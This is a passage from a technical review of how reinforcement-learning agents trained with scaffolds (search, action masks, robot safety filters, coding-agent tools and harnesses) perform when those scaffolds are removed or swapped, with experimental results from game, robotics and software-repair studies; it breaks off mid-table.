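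Rewarding the network only for games won through search could improve it much less than training it to imitate the search. If the search would choose the second move whether the network gave it a probability of 0.2 or 0.7, the game's result and $\tilde R$ are the same either way. The imitation term changes the network's raw score for each move in proportion to $\pi-p$, so the update is largest where the search's probabilities differ most from the network's. Imitating the search is a form of distillation, which developers also use on language models.

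The value $v$ still comes from outcomes reached through search, so a high value can be correct for a position that the network would win with search but lose without it.

### The bare network improves, but search keeps its lead

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, was about 2,000 Elo points stronger with search than its raw network was alone, according to *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2019), which cites the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper. A 400-point Elo lead means an expected score of ten to one, so a 2,000-point lead would mean 100,000 to one. But this compares one trained network with and without search, so it doesn't show whether training widened or narrowed the gap.

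Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, measured the gap at several stages of training on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They trained networks to imitate three kinds of search: Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS); policy gradient search (PGS), which adjusts a temporary copy of the network instead of building a tree; and a simpler search that mostly plays out continuations with the unchanged network. They then plotted the strength of the raw networks, playing without search, during training. The network trained with MCTS was the strongest and the one trained with the simplest search was the weakest, so better search during training produced a better raw network.

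For the network trained with PGS on a 9×9 board, they also measured how many Elo points each kind of search added at test time:

| Stage of training | Lead with PGS | Lead with MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 466 | 481 |
| Epoch 230 | 198 | 244 |
| Epoch 450 | 166 | 171 |

Between epochs 10 and 450, the bare network gained about 300 points more than the same network with search, so the fit to the scaffold is negative. The MCTS column also tests transfer to a different search, and the network did at least as well with MCTS as with its training search.

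Some of the narrowing may be an artefact of the matches, which started from every legal first move, including many that give one side a large advantage. Once both players are good enough to exploit that advantage, they tend to split the games, which shrinks the rating difference. The gap was also larger on a bigger board, with search still adding 269 points on 13×13 at the end of training with MCTS, compared with 123 on 9×9.

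MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns to predict the course of a game rather than using a simulator with built-in rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained it with 800 simulations per move in Go and 50 in Atari video games, then tested the same networks with other amounts of search (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). In Go, longer searches improved play greatly throughout training. In Ms. Pacman the gain was much smaller but never disappeared. Across all 57 Atari games, the fully trained networks played well with the policy alone, improved slightly with up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search.

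They also trained networks for Ms. Pacman with different amounts of search and tested them all with 50 simulations. The networks trained with more search did better. Since the search at test time was the same, the extra search during training must have improved the weights.

A recent chess program has a gap almost as large as AlphaGo Zero's. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network with 6.3 million parameters from scratch in 2.5 days on eight GPUs, mostly with 300 to 600 searches per move. Braun then rated it in matches against the chess engine Stockfish:

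| Searches per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

Half of the 1,593-point gain comes from the first 100 searches. During training, the network's rating rose both without search and with 64 searches. The exact gaps are uncertain because Braun tested each search budget against Stockfish at two different limits on Stockfish's search, and the two ratings differed by up to 128 points.

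A lasting gap between a network's scores with and without search does not by itself show that the network depends on search. If search stopped improving on the network, $\pi$ would equal $p$ and the network would have nothing left to learn from the imitation term. A better network also guides the search better, so both scores tend to rise together. The network's own quality can still matter a good deal when it always plays with search. Braun found that deeper search did not make up for a weaker network. A small network trained to reproduce a larger one's predictions trailed it by 176 points when both used 25 searches and by 258 points when both used 250.

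The network can also learn the wrong things if the search is poor. An earlier version of Braun's program searched less in the late positions of long games and left those positions out of the main training data so that noisy endings would not dominate it. The program then often failed to finish games it was winning, and at the worst point 27–32% of games hit the length limit. Shallow searches supplied the results for these unfinished games, so 36–38% of new training positions had unreliable targets, which made later play worse. The program recovered after Braun restored full search in endgames and made several other changes.

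### Errors that search conceals

Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four, games for which the correct result of every position is known. With search, the tic-tac-toe agent quickly learned to draw against a perfect opponent. In the dissertation *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) repeated these matches without search, and performance dropped considerably. Grupen plots the drop but doesn't give a number.

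The removal test alone doesn't establish Grupen's claim that search is a "crutch" that keeps the network from generalising, because the experiment includes no network trained without search. The test was also harsh, because without search the network sampled its moves from its probabilities instead of taking the most likely one, and a perfect opponent exploits every losing mistake. A player that picks a safe move 95% of the time would get through four such choices only 81% of the time.

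The researchers also compared the network's predicted value with the true result in every legal tic-tac-toe position. The errors were largest in positions that the agent had rarely or never visited during training. In some positions, the network gave the highest probability to a winning move but predicted a loss. Grupen and colleagues call this policy-value misalignment and attribute it to the loss function, which trains the policy and value predictions separately and doesn't require them to agree. An agent can have both problems and still play perfectly with search.

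To measure misalignment, they build a second policy from the values $v$ alone. It gives each move a probability proportional to $e^{v(s_a)}$, where $s_a$ is the position after the move. The misalignment is the KL divergence of this policy from the agent's usual one.

This measure isn't zero even for a network whose predictions agree perfectly. If values lie between −1 and 1, the second policy can't make any move more than $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as another. With one winning move and four losing ones, correct values give the winning move a probability of only 65%. An agent that always plays the winning move would therefore have a misalignment of 0.43. A fall in the measure could be partly due to the agent becoming less decisive.

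The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. First, the agent sometimes chooses its move from the value-based policy instead of the search. Second, the program compares each position it encounters with rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped versions, and adds the version whose predicted value differs most from the original's to the training data.

| Measure (lower is better) | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
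|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, generalisation error of values | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, value error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, misalignment | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four, value error | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four, misalignment | 0.975 | 0.425 |

The value errors are squared, so confidently predicting a loss in a won position gives an error of about 4. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, misalignment fell by about half. Only 0.6% of positions had an error above 3, 6.9 times fewer than with AlphaZero.

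The results for the two larger games come from positions chosen because AlphaZero misjudged them. Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play its lowest-rated move throughout 100,000 games and kept the endgame positions whose values it got badly wrong. They found 10,241 such positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. Looking for VISA-VIS's failures in the same way might have produced different positions, so the comparison probably favors VISA-VIS.

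The dissertation also tests the VISA-VIS network without search in tic-tac-toe, where it played significantly better than AlphaZero's network, though not perfectly. Both agents had trained with the same number of simulations per move, so ordinary AlphaZero training apparently left the network without some skill it could have learned. This supports Grupen's "crutch" claim better than the drop in performance does.

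### Removing a mask on invalid actions

In many games most actions are invalid at any given moment. Developers often mask them, which sets their probability to practically zero before the agent chooses. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four equally likely actions, the third of which is invalid. The agent samples the first action and earns a reward of 1. The policy gradient with respect to the four raw scores is then

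$$\text{without a mask: }(0.75,\,-0.25,\,-0.25,\,-0.25)\qquad \text{with a mask: }(0.67,\,-0.33,\,0,\,-0.33)$$

When an invalid action is masked, its score gets no update, whatever the reward. A masked agent can therefore learn to play perfectly while its raw scores are still highest for actions that the game would reject. The effect is the same when a language-model trainer applies the sampler's truncation in the update.

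Huang and Ontañón trained agents in a simple real-time strategy game, where a worker earns points by harvesting resources and bringing them back to base. At each step the agent picks a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. The mask limited the agent to squares with a valid unit. For comparison, they trained other agents without a mask and penalized each invalid action by 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The last column shows the best of these.

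| Map size | Trained and tested with mask | Mask removed for the test | Never masked, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 40.0 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

Removing the mask reduced the agents' performance more on larger maps, which have more invalid squares. On the three larger maps, the agents with the mask removed still did far better than agents that had trained without one, most of which hardly ever found a reward. Training with the scaffold improved the agent's performance without it here, even though the agent also came to rely on the scaffold.

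Training with the mask also taught the agents to avoid some invalid actions on their own. On the largest map, a random choice of square is valid about 0.3% of the time. With the mask removed, the trained agent chose a valid square about 25% of the time, or in roughly 50 of 200 steps. The mask blocks direct updates to an invalid action's score, but updates to the network's shared weights still change that score indirectly. The units also start in the same corner every time, so the agent may only have learned which part of the map matters.

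*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann et al., 2026) also reports that masking consistently works better than penalties. As its title suggests, training without a mask can also suppress valid actions. Penalizing an action where it is invalid can make the agent less likely to choose it in similar situations where it would be useful, because the same weights determine its probability in both.

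MuZero's network, by contrast, learns to avoid illegal moves. The program masks them only at the start of each search, and Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. The difference probably comes from the loss. MuZero's network is trained to match the search's full distribution over moves, which gives illegal moves zero probability, so any probability the network gives them counts as an error. Huang and Ontañón's masked policy gradient leaves illegal moves out of the update.

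### Removing a safety filter

A mask rules an action out, whereas safety filters in robotics usually replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The filter in *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) limits how fast a robot may approach an obstacle, and the limit falls as the robot gets closer. Every proposed speed above the limit earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the policy to slow down by itself. This is the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues analysed.

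Yang and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal among obstacles, with and without the filter. They also tried the usual remedy, a penalty for proposing actions far from the safe one. Over 1,000 random test layouts, the success rates were:

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
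| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When tested without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no safety aid. During training, the unaided policy lost reward whenever it hit something, while the filter largely kept the other policy from having that experience. We can't calculate the filter-trained policy's fit to the filter because the table is missing scores, and the filter might have helped the unaided policy just as much.

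With the penalty added, the policy kept nearly all of its safe behaviour once the filter was removed, and the penalty seems to explain most of this. The policy trained with the penalty alone scored only 0.8 points lower, a difference well within the noise for 1,000 tests. With random disturbances added to the robot's movement, the gap widened to 91.7% for the policy trained with both against 87.6% for the penalty alone, so training with the filter may help the bare policy somewhat in harder conditions. The filter also made training faster and prevented collisions during it. Yang and colleagues also used both the filter and the penalty to train a policy for a humanoid robot in simulation. Running that policy without the filter, a real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs.

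*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it. The paper adds that this doesn't matter if the filter stays on in deployment, which is the case it assumes. For algorithms that learn from stored experience, it mentions the option of treating the filter as an expert and storing the safe action instead of the one the agent proposed. That would bring the filter closer to the role that search plays in AlphaZero.

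If the filter stays on, it matters more whether it limits what the agent can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce the performance an agent eventually reaches. In its experiments, the filtered agents had no safety violations in two tasks across five training runs. Agents trained without a filter had many at first, then fewer as they learned to avoid them. These results don't show how the filtered agents would behave if the filter were removed.

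Turning off the filter on a real car or robot can be dangerous, so developers may prefer to count how often the filter intervenes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a simulated drifting car whose filter made heavy corrections early in training and far fewer later. The policy had evidently learned to propose safer actions. But the filter was on throughout, and its corrections kept the car out of the situations that would have followed a mistake. A policy that rarely needs correcting could therefore still fail badly after its first uncorrected mistake.

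## Removal tests on coding and tool-using agents

HarnessAdapt-RL, the October 2026 method from *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, adjusts both the prompt text and the tools that help a coding agent during training. One of the paper's experiments gave the model hints that nearly stated the answer. The hints raised its success during training, but once they were removed, it did worse than a model trained without hints.

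### Hints that nearly give away the answer

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to fix bugs in ten Python projects. Training made two passes over 1,058 tasks from R2E-Gym-Lite, a public collection. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed the task's tests and 0 otherwise. The basic harness, mini-swe-agent, gave the model little more than a command-line shell.

The study compared three kinds of written guidance, called skills. A near-answer hint gives the file, function and variables to change, along with the edit to make. A mechanism-level skill explains in about 100 words how a repair works and when it applies, without file names or code. A skill bank holds up to ten general procedures. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrote the guidance after reading records of the agent's attempts.

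The researchers then removed the guidance and tested the models on three sets of real software issues: SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. The table shows the percentage of issues solved in a single attempt.

| Training | Verified | Multilingual | Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 19.3 | 31.8 | 31.1 |
| GRPO, no guidance | 47.8 | 24.7 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| GRPO, near-answer hints | 45.4 | 22.3 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
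| GRPO, mechanism-level skills | 52.2 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 38.3 |
| GRPO, skill bank | 48.2 | 20.3 | 33.8 | 34.1 |

The model trained with hints averaged only 1.6 points more than the untrained model, and it scored lower on Pro. This happened even though about a quarter of its training had no hints (the second pass gave guidance on only 512 of the tasks).

One likely reason is that the hints let the model skip most of the work. Training rollouts with the hints averaged about 19,100 tokens, compared with 32,200 under plain GRPO and 27,500 with mechanism-level skills. When the prompt names the faulty function, a model that is good at finding bugs gets little more reward than one that is bad at it, so the reward does little to improve bug-finding, much as it does little to improve tool calls that a harness repairs. With mechanism-level skills, the model still had to find the code and write the change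 itself.

The hints also left GRPO with fewer groups of mixed outcomes, the only groups it can learn from. Mixed groups made up 39.0% of the total with hints, compared with 46.5% with mechanism-level skills. All four attempts succeeded in 27.5% of groups with hints, compared with 13.8% with skills. The shortage of mixed groups probably explains less of the result, since the hinted model still had 825 to learn from, compared with 984.

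Plain GRPO made eight attempts per task and the guided runs made four, so some of the hinted model's deficit against plain GRPO may come from having half as many rollouts. There was no unguided run with four attempts under the basic harness to check this. The comparison between hints and mechanism-level skills doesn't have this problem. Mechanism-level skills led hints by 5.4 points across all 1,442 test tasks, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 7.2.

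### How the harness changed during training

HarnessAdapt-RL combines mechanism-level skills with changes to the tools and hooks. A tool is a command the model can choose to call, such as one that restores a file to its original version. A hook is code that adds a message in response to an event, such as a warning when the model keeps repeating the same command. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, read recent rollouts, looked for recurring problems and wrote the changes. It had up to five rounds to do this at the start of each pass through the tasks.

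The researchers tested each proposal by running the current and proposed harnesses with the same model on the same 46 tasks, with four attempts at each task. They measured the pass rate and what they call the trainable rate, the share of rollouts that GRPO could learn from because they finished within the limits and belonged to a group with both successes and failures. They kept a proposal if it raised at least one rate and lowered neither. Six of the nine proposals passed.

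This rule can reject a harness that makes the agent more successful. One proposed hook prompted the model to check its patch against the task's requirements. It raised the pass rate by 2.7% in relative terms but lowered the trainable rate by 7.0%, so the researchers rejected it. They accepted a later version that came with a tool for viewing the edits.

Chance probably decided some of these cases. The smallest accepted rise in the pass rate was a relative 3.5%. If about 40% of the 184 attempts were passing, that is only two or three more successes.

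By the second pass, the model was running far fewer tests on its own patches. With the harness from the first pass, the average fell from 2.83 tests per rollout to 1.21. It also fell by about 45% in the runs that used the basic harness throughout, so the new tools were not the main cause. GPT-5.6 Sol responded by changing the patch-preparation tool so that it ran related tests automatically. The harness now handled a step that the model was doing less often, which gave the model less incentive to learn to do it alone.

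### The trained model with and without its tools

The final harness had eight tools and five hooks. To measure the effect of training with them, the researchers compared the HarnessAdapt-RL model with the model trained on mechanism-level skills under the basic harness. They tested both models under both harnesses, without skills.

| Benchmark | Harness in training | Tested with basic harness | Tested with evolved harness | Difference |
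|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Basic | 52.2 | 54.2 | +2.0 |
| Verified | Evolving | 52.8 | 57.6 | +4.8 |
| Multilingual | Basic | 28.0 | 33.3 | +5.3 |
| Multilingual | Evolving | 29.6 | 37.3 | +7.7 |
| Pro | Basic | 34.6 | 36.9 | +2.3 |
| Pro | Evolving | 35.0 | 39.7 | +4.7 |

Most of the advantage from training with the evolving tools appeared only when the tools were present. Under the basic harness, the model that had trained with them led by 0.6, 1.6 and 0.4 points on the three benchmarks, and by an average of 0.7 points over all the tasks (interval −0.9 to 2.3). Under the evolved harness, it led by 3.4, 4.0 and 2.8 points, and by an average of 3.3 over all the tasks (interval 1.4 to 5.1).

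The model had still improved a great deal without them. Under the basic harness, it beat the untrained model by 10.6, 10.3 and 3.2 points. But the model that never trained with the tools gained almost as much, so nearly all of this improvement came from the rest of the training. The whole gain, from the untrained model in the basic harness to the trained model in the evolved one, divides as follows:

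| Source of the gain, in points | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training under the basic harness | 10.0 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| Giving that model the evolved tools at test time | 2.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Training with the tools: part that remains without them | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Training with the tools: part that needs them | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total | 15.4 | 18.0 | 7.9 |

The last part averages 2.5 points over all tasks, with an interval of 1.0 to 4.2. It compares two ways of training, so it isn't quite the fit defined earlier. Measuring that fit would require the untrained model's score in the evolved harness.

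This part could come from the model adapting to the tools, or from the researchers keeping the tools that suited this particular model. In another run, which helps separate these explanations, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B in the finished harness from the start. The new model scored 56.8%, 38.3% and 38.9%, within a point of the original on every benchmark, although nobody had selected the tools to suit it. Training in the finished harness therefore seems to be enough to produce this part.

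Without the evolved tools, the model could still use the basic harness's shell to read files, restore them and run tests. Removing the tools also removed their instructions, so some of the drop may be the readout drift that Mu and colleagues measured.

The researchers trained each configuration only once, and their intervals cover variation between tasks, not between training runs, so a lead of 0.7 points could easily reverse in another run. The larger differences look more reliable, since two pairs of runs with similar training but different harness schedules differed by only 0.4 and 0.6 points overall. These results all come from one 9-billion-parameter model doing software repair, and a larger model may need less help from such tools.

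### Models trained with diagnostic tools or Python

Two other groups published enough scores to fill in the four-score table. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do machine-learning work, such as improving a program that makes predictions from a dataset. They gave the agents 67 extra tools for inspecting data, checking code and diagnosing experiments. The agents first imitated demonstrations by Gemini 3.6 Flash and then trained by reinforcement learning. In the test without the extra tools, the agents could still edit files and run code.

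Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, gave reasoning models a Python interpreter for competition maths. They trained the models on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, and tested them on BeyondAIME, a hard problem set.

| Model and test | Without tools, before → after | With tools, before → after | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, 35B, familiar task types | 34.4 → 51.2 | 35.6 → 69.2 | +16.8 |
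| Machine learning, 35B, new data or targets | 29 → 41 | 31 → 48 | +5 |
| Machine learning, 8B, familiar task types | 24.4 → 49.2 | 24.8 → 52.4 | +2.8 |
| Machine learning, 8B, new data or targets | 23 → 28 | 20 → 36 | +11 |
| Maths, 4B | 54.3 → 58.5 | 50.3 → 71.3 | +16.8 |
| Maths, 30B | 66.0 → 71.0 | 58.0 → 82.5 | +19.5 |

Every model improved when tested without its tools, but fit to the scaffold also accounts for part of every gain. Its share varies widely. On familiar machine-learning tasks, fit is half of the 35B model's gain and a tenth of the 8B model's. On tasks with new data or targets, fit is a larger share of the 8B model's gain than of the 35B model's, but that test has only ten tasks. In maths, fit is about four-fifths of the gain for both models.

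A large fit to a Python interpreter is unsurprising, since a model that learns to search thousands of cases with a program can't do the same in prose. Some of the fit also comes from training away the harm that access to the tool did at the start. The untrained 4B maths model scored 4 points lower when Python was available, even though it averaged fewer than one Python call per ten attempts.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the 35B machine-learning agent used the information its tools returned. Hiding that information but leaving the tools in place lowered success by 14.8 points, whereas rewording the outputs lowered it by only 0.8. This agent had trained with an extra reward for each tool call that became more likely once a copy of the model saw a summary of the solution. Another agent, trained only on final success, lost just 1.6 points when the researchers hid the information. It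 made about nine tool calls per run but apparently gained little from them.

Training on demonstrations can reduce accuracy without tools more than reinforcement learning does. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 4B maths model only on solutions that used Python, its accuracy without Python fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model still wrote programs, made up their output and kept revising them, and 44% of its answers hit the length limit. When the training data also included solutions written entirely in prose, accuracy fell only to 49.0%. The model in the table went through the full recipe, including reinforcement learning. Its accuracy without Python ended above its starting point on BeyondAIME but fell from 82.5% to 79.2% on AIME 2025, though AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

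An earlier model showed a similar dependence after reinforcement learning. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a code interpreter until nearly all of its answers contained code. Its pass@k dropped significantly when they stopped the code from running. They plot the drop but don't give numbers for it in the text.

### Whether the tool helped the bare model

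A rise in the tool-free score doesn't show that training with the tool caused it, because the model also had a great deal of practice at the task. To check this, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two models with a tool that enlarges part of an image, and trained two more copies in the same way without it. They then tested all four without the tool:

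| Model | Trained with the tool | Trained without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 68.1% | 67.8% |

Training with the tool made almost no difference to how well the models performed without it. This agrees with the 0.7-point difference for the coding agent. Unlike the game-playing agents that Huang and Ontañón trained with a mask, these models learned just as much without the scaffold. They could presumably already earn some reward on their own, whereas the unmasked game agents mostly couldn't.

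Ma and colleagues also separated the problems the tool helped the models solve from those it caused them to get wrong. During training, the tool caused fewer errors, but the models got little better at using it on problems they still couldn't solve alone. In a sample of 99 such failures where the model used the tool, it enlarged the wrong part of the image in 52. In another 37, it enlarged the right part but still answered wrongly.

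How a researcher removes a tool also affects the result. Blocking a tool but leaving its description in the prompt lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL, compared with also removing the description. A test that only blocks the tool may therefore exaggerate how much the model depends on it.

Searching documents that don't contain the answer can do more harm than having no search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) took *BrowseComp-Plus*, a set of research questions with a fixed collection of documents, and removed every document that supported an answer. Without search, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With search over the remaining documents, it answered 8.0%. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. The agents evidently gave up answers they could have produced from memory, although it can be reasonable to doubt an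 answer that a long search fails to support. These are finished models with no scores from before training, so the experiment doesn't show whether training caused the problem.

### When changing the harness stops paying

The kind of failure may indicate whether a developer should improve the harness or the weights. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DeepPlanning, in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and attractions and writes a travel plan that a program scores from 0 to 1. Another model repeatedly rewrote the harness around Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, without changing their weights.

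The study distinguished process failures, such as repeating a call or running out of steps, from content failures, in which the agent usually delivers a plan but the plan is poor. The new harness mainly reduced process failures. For the 4B model, loops and exhausted step budgets fell from 64% of runs to 37%, while content failures rose from 10% to 28%, as more runs got far enough to deliver a poor plan. For the 9B model, these process failures fell from 39% to 17%, and content failures hardly changed, going from 27% to 25%.

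Tian and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, to train each model to imitate its own best runs in the new harness. The scores below are for 72 tasks not used to develop the harness or train the models. Each row for a trained model shows the better of two versions.

| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness | Harness's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.133 |
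| 4B, trained | 0.290 | 0.379 | 0.089 |
| 9B, untrained | 0.323 | 0.442 | 0.119 |
| 9B, trained | 0.454 | 0.449 | −0.005 |

The fit is negative for both models, though for the 4B model it is small enough to be noise. After training, the 9B model no longer benefited from the evolved harness. Training also reduced its content failures under the original harness from 28% of runs to 5%.

Differences between the harnesses may explain why this looks like the opposite of the HarnessAdapt-RL result. The 9B model's evolved harness only added a file of written lessons to the original, so removing that file was more like removing the mechanism-level skills, whose benefits also remained after removal, than like removing tools. The 4B model's harness did include new tools, and after training that model still did better with the harness than without it.

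From these results, Tian and colleagues propose a rule:

- If many runs loop or never deliver a plan, improve the harness.
- If nearly all runs deliver a plan and poor plans are the main failure, train the weights.
- If the delivered plans score below about 0.18, don't expect a better harness to help. It gained nothing on the three models in this position.

They fitted the rule to the same models they use to illustrate it, and one case supports only half of it. Gemma 4 12B delivered a plan in 98% of runs, and its most common problem was content failures. As the rule predicts, changing the harness produced almost no gain (0.012 on held-out tasks). But training the weights produced a gain of no more than 0.018, which is also within the noise.

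Tian and colleagues also found a harness gain that training didn't reproduce. On WebArena-Lite, a set of web-browsing tasks, the evolved harness raised the 9B model's score on 117 unseen tasks from 0.256 to 0.344. Most of the gain during development came from a single edit that kept the last two web pages in the model's context instead of one. Two versions of the model, trained on successful runs in the evolved harness, scored 0.216 and 0.231 when run in the original harness. They conclude that training can absorb a change in what the model does more easily than a change in what it sees. That is plausible, since the weights can't supply the contents of a page that is no longer in the context, but the evidence comes from one model on one benchmark.

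## Transfer tests: the same trained agent under a different harness

Taking away a coding agent's tools removes help as well as the familiar setup. A different full harness gives the agent comparable help in an unfamiliar form, so it is often a fairer test of whether the training is useful outside the original harness.

As in the four-score table, we also need the untrained model's score in each harness to see how much of a gain carried over.

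### A small gain in four harnesses

Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to fix bugs in four coding harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on successful attempts from all four, then applied GRPO to 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks, or about eight per task in each harness. They trained one version of the model by comparing each attempt only with others in the same harness, and another by pooling the attempts from all four.

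They tested the models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, in the four training harnesses and in weak-ReAct, a minimal harness they had kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved the issue.

| Model | Aider | OpenHands | Qwen Code | SWE-agent | Mean of four | Unseen harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.59 | 8.13 | 7.44 | 4.04 | 5.55 | – |
| SFT | 1.97 | 8.53 | 7.44 | 4.85 | 5.70 | 4.38 |
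| SFT + GRPO, within harness | 1.66 | 10.24 | 6.94 | 5.86 | 6.18 | 4.28 |
| SFT + GRPO, pooled | 2.70 | 10.34 | 7.44 | 5.35 | 6.46 | 4.38 |

In the training harnesses, reinforcement learning added an average of 0.48 points when rewards were compared within each harness and 0.77 points when they were pooled. Most of each gain came from OpenHands. Even the larger gain is borderline. Its 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 1.52 and widens to include zero after correction for multiple comparisons.

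In the unseen harness, the differences from SFT were −0.03 points (interval −0.64 to 0.59) and +0.13 points (−0.65 to 0.92). These figures cover only tasks where the researchers could score all eight attempts by both models, so they differ slightly from the table.

The choice of harness affected the solve rate much more than training did. Averaged over six versions of the model, the solve rate was 7.13 points higher in OpenHands than in Aider. Most of this gap existed before training, since the untrained model already scored 5.5 points higher in OpenHands. The best harness also depends on the model. Seed-Coder-8B, another small model, scored 5.0% in weak-ReAct and 0.6% in SWE-agent, while untrained Qwen3-8B scored about 4% in both.

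This experiment can't show that gains from multi-harness training fail to transfer. With eight attempts per task, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 points. The gain in the training harnesses was smaller than that, so the experiment would probably have missed even a full transfer. In an earlier evaluation with four attempts per task, the pooled model scored 0.72 points higher than SFT in the unseen harness. That difference was almost as large as in the training harnesses, but it was also indistinguishable from zero.

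The low solve rates limited the training as well as the test. Only 183 of the 1,008 available tasks had both successes and failures, and most of the others failed in every harness. The model also learned from attempts recorded in advance, so its new behaviour was never scored during training. Training barely changed what the model did. Le and colleagues measured how often the models took actions such as searching, editing and running tests, and the differences between harnesses were at least 59 times as large as the differences between the SFT and pooled models within any one harness.

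In one extra run, the researchers replaced the recorded attempts with new ones halfway through. The score in the unseen harness was 0.13 points higher than without the refresh, with an interval from −0.85 to 1.10. Ordinary reinforcement learning collects new attempts throughout, and its effect on transfer could differ. The study also didn't train a model in a single harness, so it doesn't show whether training in four helped.

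### How pooled rewards credit the harness

Le and colleagues expected that pooling might reinforce behaviour specific to the more successful harnesses. In their training data, the success rate was 27.0% in OpenHands and 6.9% in Aider. In an invented example, a task is attempted eight times in each of the four harnesses, and only four attempts succeed, all in OpenHands.

Within OpenHands, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Across all 32 attempts, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The GRPO advantages are therefore:

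| Attempts | Compared within harness | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, successful | +1.00 | +2.65 |
| OpenHands, failed | −1.00 | −0.38 |
| Other harnesses, failed | 0 | −0.38 |
| Average of all OpenHands attempts | 0 | +1.13 |

Suppose the model began every OpenHands attempt with the same command. With pooling, the command gets an average advantage of +1.13 because it ran in OpenHands, even though it came before failures as often as successes.

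This bonus may do less harm than it seems. The model doesn't choose its harness, and any other command it might have tried in OpenHands would have received the same bonus. The bonus therefore works like a change in the baseline, which doesn't affect the average update. It should cancel out over many fresh attempts, leaving mainly extra noise and a change in how much each task counts. Over eight recorded attempts, it doesn't cancel exactly, and the update favors commands the model happened to sample over those it didn't.

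For the same reason, the extra training signal that pooling seems to provide doesn't always help identify the model's better actions. Comparing rewards within each harness gave 55.1% of the recorded attempts an advantage of zero, whereas pooling gave every attempt a nonzero advantage. But when all the attempts in one harness succeed, they get the same bonus regardless of which of the model's actions were better.

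The measurements fit this account. The pooled advantages carried information about the harness. Given only an attempt's pooled advantage, a classifier identified the harness 4.48 percentage points more often than it did with shuffled labels. For advantages computed within each harness, the difference was 0.02 points. Yet the two rules produced models of about the same quality. In the unseen harness, the pooled model scored 0.62 and 0.05 points higher in two training runs and 0.20 points lower in the third.

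### How much of a larger gain carries over

Larger training gains make transfer easier to measure. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan tested several open models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*). They report that every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one harness it had not trained in, and that scores varied more across harnesses after fine-tuning than before. Subtracting the untrained models' scores gives a more favourable picture:

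| Model | Source of training data | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
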